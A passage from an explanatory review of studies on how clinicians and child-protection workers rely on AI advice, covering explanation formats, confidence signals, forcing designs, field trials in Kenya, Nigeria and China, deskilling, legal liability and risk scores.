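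Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the baseline without AI, or 4.4 points with heatmaps, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps reduced that drop by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance, so clinicians who saw them were still about nine points less accurate than with no AI.

In this task, a heatmap shows which parts of the image the model relied on, but not what it inferred from them. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lungs, so a highlighted lung is compatible with either diagnosis. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant area helps only if the clinician looks at it and knows that the area is irrelevant.

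Other studies have also found that image explanations add little accuracy. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to both gains.

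Some favourable studies don't show whether explanations help professionals tell good advice from bad. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with the same kind of AI without them. Those increases would make a bad system more dangerous as well as making a good one more useful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge, so its results can't show whether the explanations informed people or merely persuaded them.

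### When the reader is a beginner

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues varied both the type of explanation and who received it. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each judged 12 images with and without an AI system, which was right on ten and wrong on two. The system gave its answer with either a confidence figure alone or one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

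AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The gains and losses for each format were:

| Explanation | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as we would expect from persuasion. Written explanations still had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with no explanation, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would raise average accuracy with any system that is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3). The overall differences between formats were not statistically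 significant, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations led to a significantly larger loss than no explanation (p = 0.035).

The way the system produced its text probably made it more persuasive. One model classified the image, and a separate language model then wrote reasons for that classification, whether or not it was right. In one case, the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. The language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, a standard warning sign, which may have been a reasonable observation but supported the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues say their instructions to the language model may also have encouraged a confident tone. Lay people also relied on low-quality written explanations more than on low-quality heatmaps or similar images.

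In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, a much harder task than telling a melanoma from a mole. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Written explanations were the least useful format, though the difference was not significant. Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence.

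That account is plausible, but the figures for physicians are weak support for it. People who are right 11.5% of the time have almost no accuracy to lose when a recommendation is wrong. The study's measure of deference has a similar problem, because it classifies people as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Someone who ignores the AI and is right on 11.5% of images would get both of any two images wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and so would often count as deferential.

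A fairer test would give the same task to people of different skill, and Xu and colleagues did add 320 medical students. After statistical adjustment, the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13). This is consistent with their conclusion. But less skilled people miss more images on their own, so they are more likely to be labelled deferential even if they rely on the AI no more than others do. The earlier evidence on experience had the same weakness, since experts were more accurate to begin with.

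One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy much better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This held even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are uncertain can order another test or ask a colleague, though the experiment allowed neither.

The protection also seemed to depend on when physicians saw the AI's answer. The share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the answer and its written explanation before making their own diagnosis, though the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

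Physicians in Xu's study gained least from written explanations, while radiologists in Spitzer's gained most from step-by-step reasoning. One possible reason is that GPT-4 reasoned towards its own diagnosis in Spitzer's experiment but justified another model's diagnosis in Xu's. Reasons written to support an answer already chosen give little information about whether that answer is right. Reasoning that comes before the answer may give more, although Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated reasons do not always reflect how they reached their answers.

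### A traffic light from three other models

Physicians often fail to notice on their own when an AI system becomes less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI system whose recommendations got worse over four blocks of cases. Their trust in the system fell a little, but only six reported afterwards that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said its reliability had fallen. A signal attached to each recommendation could alert physicians to such a decline.

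Qazi and colleagues, whose first trial found that 20 hours of AI training did not make physicians immune to flawed advice, tested a confidence signal in 2026. They asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six vignettes, and the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians could see only the recommendations. When the others opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical test questions and a traffic light for that case.

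Physicians who saw both the average accuracy figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw neither (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the group's first trial, so if the losses were similar this time, the signals recovered roughly half. The interval is wide, and the true gain could be small. The trial tested the two signals only together, so it can't show which one helped. It also had no group working without AI.

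Qazi and colleagues set out in the trial's registration how they compute the colour. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation. The software averages the three ratings and compares the result with ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. The light is red if the average is below the benchmark, orange if it is at or above the benchmark but under 100%, and green only if it is 100%. With an invented benchmark of 80%, it would work like this:

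| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 45% | 82% | Orange |
| 80%, 75%, 70% | 75% | Red |

In the third row, averaging hides one model's very low confidence rating, so the physician sees the same colour as in the second row. That model may be the only one to have detected a dangerous drug interaction. If the colour were based on the lowest of the three ratings, this light would be red, but there would be more false alarms.

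A more serious failure occurs when the models share an error. If all three rate outdated treatment advice highly, the light will be orange or green, and the physician will be less likely to check. The trial probably understated this risk because people planted the errors, and a language model has a good chance of spotting a mistake inserted into otherwise sensible text. In ordinary use, the mistakes would come from ChatGPT itself, and one of the three raters is the model that wrote the recommendation. The other two come from different companies, but earlier sections described evidence that language models tend to choose the same actions and that a wrong diagnosis in the text they read can steer them. Asking each model for its own diagnosis before showing it the recommendation would reduce the steering, but not the shared errors.

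How useful the light is also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, 88% of red lights are justified (35 of every 40). If a working system is wrong only 5% of the time, 100 recommendations would produce about 13 red lights, and only three or four would be justified. Physicians might reasonably learn to ignore them. False alarms also reduce accuracy, because some physicians will abandon correct advice when they see red.

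A single model's confidence signal also has weaknesses, since the model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. In Buçinca's 2021 experiment, one group saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only an explanation.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can change what people must do before accepting a recommendation, instead of adding information. Medicine already uses cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis becomes final. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice with 199 lay people in the United States.

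The participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

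| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Even with the forcing designs, participants did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the 30-second wait seems to have worked about as well as making people commit to an answer.

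The forcing designs improved accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed because participants did worse on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right. Calculating from the table, I estimate that they picked the right ingredient on roughly 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for participants who saw the AI's suggestion at once. If those effects held for other systems, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. They would still be worthwhile for decisions in which following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

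People also liked these designs less. They rated them significantly more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, and across the experiment they tended to prefer the systems with which they did worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preferences might therefore choose the system that protects least against AI errors. Forced waiting also takes time, since 30 seconds on each of 50 scans adds up to 25 minutes, and a radiologist could spend the wait on another task without thinking about the case.

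The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, a trait that describes how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups gained similarly on the easier first choice. Professionals may score higher on this trait than the average online participant, but we can't tell from this experiment how tired or hurried professionals would respond.

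### Help that changes with the person and the case

If an immediate recommendation is best in one case and a forced pause in another, software could choose between them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, developed a method for this. They treat a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent repeatedly observes a situation, acts and receives a reward. It has three parts:

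- The state is what the software knows before each decision, such as the person's need for cognition, their knowledge of the topic and the AI's uncertainty.
- The action is the kind of help it gives, such as no help, a recommendation, an explanation without a recommendation, or help on request.
- The reward is whatever the designer wants more of, such as correct decisions, learning or enjoyment of the task.

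The software learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state to earn the most reward over the whole series. It learns offline, from records of how earlier people responded to each kind of help, without having to experiment on new users. A policy might give a novice a recommendation when the AI is sure, and give someone who knows the topic only an explanation when the AI is unsure.

An earlier version of the work, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), focused on rewarding accurate decisions and learning about the task. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, people in two experiments made significantly more accurate decisions with policies that rewarded accuracy than with fixed support that gave them the answers. In many cases, people using these policies also outperformed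 both people working alone and the AI alone, a result found in few of the studies in earlier sections. Buçinca argues that laws requiring human oversight of high-stakes AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, assume too readily that a person will catch the system's errors.

Xu and colleagues suggest a simpler form of adaptation for clinicians but have not tested it. The software would give a short reason in routine cases and more evidence, such as similar images or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Clinicians would then spend more of their time on disagreements, where Liu and Wu's reminders had their effect.

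Adaptive support would be harder to build for a hospital than for an experiment. The software would need records of how doctors with different skills respond to each kind of help and whether their decisions were right, and many hospitals do not have these records. The rules for choosing which help to give could also go out of date whenever the hospital replaced the underlying model, because the best help for a model that errs in one case out of five may be wrong for one that errs in one out of fifty.

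## Evidence from working clinics

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases or stored images, and many included far more wrong advice than a working system would give. In a clinic, the advice is usually sound, other patients are waiting, and the clinician is responsible for the result. The most detailed evidence on language models in real consultations comes from primary care in Kenya and Nigeria, where non-physician staff see many of the patients. The Kenyan studies are about AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi.

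### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda's clinical officers diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a supervised year of practice. The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, ran only when the clinical officer clicked a button. GPT-4o then used the notes to suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found a new diagnostic insight in 94% of the tool's responses, but the clinical officers changed their list of possible diagnoses in only 184 records (13%). In 62% of records they changed nothing, and often there was no risk to correct. But in 362 records (25%), the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan after the tool had given helpful guidance. A tool can therefore offer many new options without widening the set that clinicians act on.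 In a related study, clinicians told interviewers that they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't suit local conditions, such as when it suggested a drug they could not get.

The reviewers rated 115 responses (7.8%) as harmful, most often because of an unsuitable drug. Of these, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. By contrast, clinicians used the tool's advice to remove or reduce a risk in their own first notes only 22% of the time.

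The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians prefer bad advice. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that the tool had mostly endorsed or failed to mention a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could therefore count as following harmful advice by leaving a wrong prescription unchanged, but had to change something to count as following good advice. Inertia probably explains some of the gap between 58% and 22%.

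Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 to check the notes automatically whenever a clinician finished a section. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could choose to open. A red pop-up meant a serious concern. She had to acknowledge it before continuing but could keep her plan unchanged. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, saw advice in a yellow box to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

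Such a tool works only if clinicians keep reading its alerts. During testing, red alerts about missing details in the patient's history appeared so often that Penda relaxed the rule. Because of a software fault, acknowledging one alert also set off another. These problems cause alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the new version, which Penda had given to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred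 in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. These rates depend heavily on who rates the visits, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in taking histories and ordering tests, but the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. They also left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda's managers read the alerts, thought most of them were good, and began coaching clinicians to resolve them. The managers also told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share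 of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Penda had also made the software faster, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Coaching people to clear alerts will reduce errors when the alerts are good, but would teach over-reliance on a worse system.

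Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients to ask this question.

### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

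A follow-up trial, with three of the same researchers, tested whether patients benefited (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed and dying.

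| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio with AI Consult (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The notes improved clearly, but the trial did not establish any benefit to patients. WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, based on an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, but the decrease was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common among patients whose clinician had the tool (102, or 2.2%) than among the rest (94, or 2.0%). The two results can differ because the researchers randomised clinicians, so clinics contributed patients unevenly to the two groups. One clinic contributed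 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjustment allows for differences between clinics, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction with the analysis is weak evidence of a benefit.

The trial was also too small to find a realistic effect. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but a tool that removes about one treatment error in eight is unlikely to halve the number of patients who get worse, especially as many illnesses treated in primary care clear up anyway. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used earlier versions of the tool, since Penda had offered the first one to all its clinics. If they had learned from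 it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. This looks like widespread under-reliance, whereas the experiments with planted errors might lead us to expect over-reliance. When a system is usually right, clinicians have many more chances to neglect good advice than to follow wrong advice.

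### When better notes do not mean better care

The Kenyan reviewers judged written records, and a study in Nigeria shows why that can mislead. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards compared the two plans without knowing which came first.

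The health workers revised their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and most said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes later also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own.

Someone who reads only the notes can't see what the health worker missed. Suppose a health worker misses a child's fast breathing and records only a cough and a mild fever. The LLM suggests a plan for a cold and a remote reviewer approves it, but the physician in the room sees that the child may have pneumonia. To test this explanation, Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms that the physician had recorded. Its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information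 was only part of the problem.

The health workers were also only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Participants in the laboratory experiments had trouble telling good advice from bad too.

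There are reasons to be cautious about generalising from the Kano study. The health workers had less clinical training than Kenya's clinical officers, and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The study used the physician's plan as the standard, although two good physicians may treat the same patient differently. No patient was treated according to the health workers' plans, so the study could not show whose treatment would have worked better.

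Even so, the result makes the Kenyan improvements harder to interpret, because Korom and colleagues and Agweyu and colleagues both measured quality mainly from notes that clinicians wrote while the LLM checked them. In the earlier study, two OpenAI models also rated the notes and found larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians did (19% and 22%, compared with 13%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. The same doubt applies to the finding that clinical officers ignored good advice, because they had seen the patient and may sometimes have had a reason they didn't write down.

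### Did a chatbot's report change specialists' decisions?

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in western China that tested more directly whether an AI's advice changes what doctors decide. The trial assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals either to use a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist without it. PreA interviewed the patient for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with a medical history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone, usually in about 15 seconds.

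Consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used PreA on their own (3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4). A suggested diagnosis could easily steer a doctor in such a short meeting, so the researchers looked for signs of this in the specialists' notes. They trained a classifier to tell notes written after a PreA report (assisted notes) from notes written without one, and it did no better than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines how many assisted notes it found with how often its "assisted" labels were right, was 0.57 out of 1. A coin flip would score about the same, because about two thirds of the 876 notes were assisted. The groups also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments per patient.

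Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against some kinds of influence, because the classifier or the counts would probably have shown it if doctors had copied PreA's phrases or routinely ordered more tests after reading its reports. However, the researchers had put the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, which removed the sign of influence that is easiest to detect.

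The test is much weaker at detecting anchoring, because it compares sets of notes rather than decisions about the same patient. If PreA wrongly suggested acid reflux for ten patients with a stomach ulcer and an ulcer for ten patients with reflux, and the doctors accepted every suggestion, they would make 20 wrong diagnoses. But the notes would contain as many ulcers and as many cases of reflux as before, and each note would look normal for its diagnosis, so the classifier would find no difference.

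The specialists' diagnoses largely matched those of the chatbot, PreA, in 67% of cases and conflicted in a few per cent, while the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. As with overlapping lists of diagnoses, this agreement doesn't show that PreA influenced the doctors unless there is a comparison group. The researchers could have let the control patients use PreA too and hidden its reports from their doctors, as Penda did with its alerts. If doctors who saw the reports agreed with them more often than doctors who didn't, the difference would be due to the reports.

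### Advice that redirects tests

AI advice may change who gets unnecessary tests rather than reduce their number. In the Nigerian study, the LLM's feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that turned out to be negative. Detection rates for these two conditions did not increase significantly.

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when a chest X-ray might show a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. A small one is easy to miss on an X-ray and can become life-threatening. A CT scan shows it clearly but costs more and exposes the patient to more radiation. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 X-rays online to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. The doctors judged each image alone, then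 saw it with an AI system's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

The recorded intention to order a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The rise was 32 percentage points for patients with a pneumothorax and 6 points for those without. Part of the rise comes from the survey's design. In the first question, a doctor could ask for a scan only by answering that she was unsure. If she answered that there was a pneumothorax, the researchers recorded no scan, so a scan she had already planned counted as an increase when she reported it in the second question. Cırıl and colleagues acknowledge that the two questions do not measure the same thing.

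In 339 judgements, a doctor at first declared an X-ray clear when it showed a subtle pneumothorax. After seeing the AI's mark, the doctors ordered a scan in 211 of these cases (62%), so the marks led to many scans that patients needed. But every AI output in the study was correct, so the study can't show how many scans false alarms would cause.

Half of the X-rays in the survey showed a pneumothorax, far more than in a working emergency department. If only one in 100 did and doctors responded as they did in the survey, the AI would add about six scans per 100 X-rays, nearly all for patients without a pneumothorax. The survey was a simulation, so a hospital would need to track its real scan orders to find out whether the extra scans were worthwhile.

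### Skill after routine use

The best-known evidence on professionals who use AI every day comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight such growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were highly experienced.

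The study can't show whether the doctors had come to depend on the software and searched less carefully without it, because it was observational and had no comparison centres that never adopted AI. Anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall in detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, compared with 795), so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3%, which is also below the original 28.4%. This fits Osmani's explanation, since the software should have raised detection if nothing else had changed, but a loss of skill could also have lowered detection both with and without the software. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability, so a lapse of attention on days without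 the software may be more likely than lost skill.

The Kenyan data seem to show the reverse. Over the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians learned from the alerts to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. However, the same tool gave the alerts and measured the improvement, so clinicians may simply have learned to write records that did not trigger red alerts. Nobody tested how they worked after losing access to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could still erode skill.

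The two tools also work differently. The colonoscopy software highlights a growth while the doctor is still searching, so she gets less practice at finding it herself. AI Consult comments on what the clinical officer has already written, so it gives feedback on the officer's own judgement. If that explains the different results, tools that respond to a professional's judgement would be less likely to weaken professionals' skills than tools that act before it. The Polish and Kenyan studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. A direct test would switch off both kinds of tool for a random group of experienced users.

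### The legal incentive to agree

Clinicians must also consider what will happen if a patient sues. Suppose an AI system flags a possible brain bleed on a scan, and the radiologist thinks it is a false alarm. If she overrules it and is right, she spares the patient an unnecessary test but gets little credit. If she is wrong, the record will show that the software flagged the bleed. Ordering another scan protects her in both cases, even when she thinks it is pointless.

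Experiments with mock jurors, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, suggest that her worry is reasonable (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or lung cancer in a patient who then died or was badly harmed. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also found nothing wrong. Fewer blamed the radiologist when told how often the AI makes mistakes, presumably because they then understood that radiologists have to dismiss some of its flags.

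How a radiologist works with the AI also affects whether jurors blame them. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to have doctors form their own opinion first, in addition to improving accuracy, but many radiologists do not have time to read every scan twice.

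These experiments measure lay people's opinions about invented cases in which the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. They don't show how real courts will decide, and there are few precedents. They also don't measure whether fear of blame changes what doctors do. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. If that happens, many doctors will appear to agree with the AI when they privately don't, and a hospital that counts overrides will overestimate how much doctors trust the AI.

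In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. Publishing error rates should help doctors who disagree with the AI, if real jurors respond as the mock jurors did. But a shield that protected doctors who followed bad advice, and not those who wrongly rejected good advice, would make agreeing with the AI even legally safer than it is now.

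## Risk scores in child protection

When a teacher, police officer, nurse or relative reports a concern to a hotline, child-protection staff decide whether to send an investigator (screening in) or not (screening out). They have often never met the family, and they usually have only a few minutes and one person's account. Agencies in the United States receive four million such reports a year, too many to visit every family, according to *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). A missed case can leave a child with someone who is hurting them, while a needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for the family.

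Some counties now show staff a risk score at this point. The score indicates a level of risk rather than an action, so it leaves more of the decision to the worker than a recommendation such as "give fluids". Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score since 2016. Its highest scores also trigger a default recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override.

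### How old records become a score

The tool that Grimon and Mills studied, in a large Colorado county that they do not name, is typical. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand took about 500,000 records of children reported between 2010 and 2014, and looked at which of them the authorities had placed in foster care within two years. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability:

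probability of removal = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact from the records, such as whether the family has been reported before, and each b is the weight that best fits the past cases. The fitting method, called the lasso, penalises large weights and so drops facts that add little to the prediction. The software then sorts children into 20 bands. The chance of removal within two years is less than 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a child who scores 15, and 48% for a child who scores 20. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model ranks the first higher about 76% of the time.

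The score does not reflect the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the servers that calculate it. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. A child with no such history may therefore score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A child with a long history may score 20 even when the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The county trained its staff on examples like these.

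The model also predicts the agency's own action rather than abuse itself. The first version of the Allegheny tool predicted both removal and further reports about the child. The county later stopped predicting further reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Removal is a firmer sign of danger, but it still depends on human decisions. If staff used to remove poor children more readily than others, the model will have learned to give poor children higher scores. And if high scores lead staff to remove more children, the model will look more accurate than it is.

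### Judging decisions when staff visit only some families

The selective labels problem, which also affects studies of bail, is severe here. The Colorado county investigates about 30% of the reports its teams discuss. The agency may offer voluntary help or send the police for the other 70%, but without an investigation it often does not find out whether the child was safe. When it does investigate, the investigation itself may change what happens next.

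Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) had to rely on the county's own records in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, an early evaluation of the Allegheny score. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures are reasonable but weak. An investigator who expects trouble may be more likely to act, and two months without a report may mean only that no teacher or nurse saw the child.

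Grimon and Mills avoided much of this by using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They also randomised access to the score, so the groups with and without it were alike to begin with. Suppose each group contains 100 reported children, of whom 10 would end up in hospital without help, and staff investigate 30. If staff with the score pick five of the 10 and staff without it pick three, then five uninvestigated children in the first group will reach hospital, compared with seven in the second. Less harm among the uninvestigated children shows that staff with the score chose better. This comparison doesn't require knowing what would have happened to the children whom staff did investigate.

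### The Colorado trial

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. After someone read a report aloud, a team member looked up the family in the software, which displayed the children's scores only for randomly selected households. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Staff did not have to consult the score, but according to their notes they did so in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

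Grimon and Mills chose six kinds of hospital visit that are associated with maltreatment and compared the number per child in the two groups:

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
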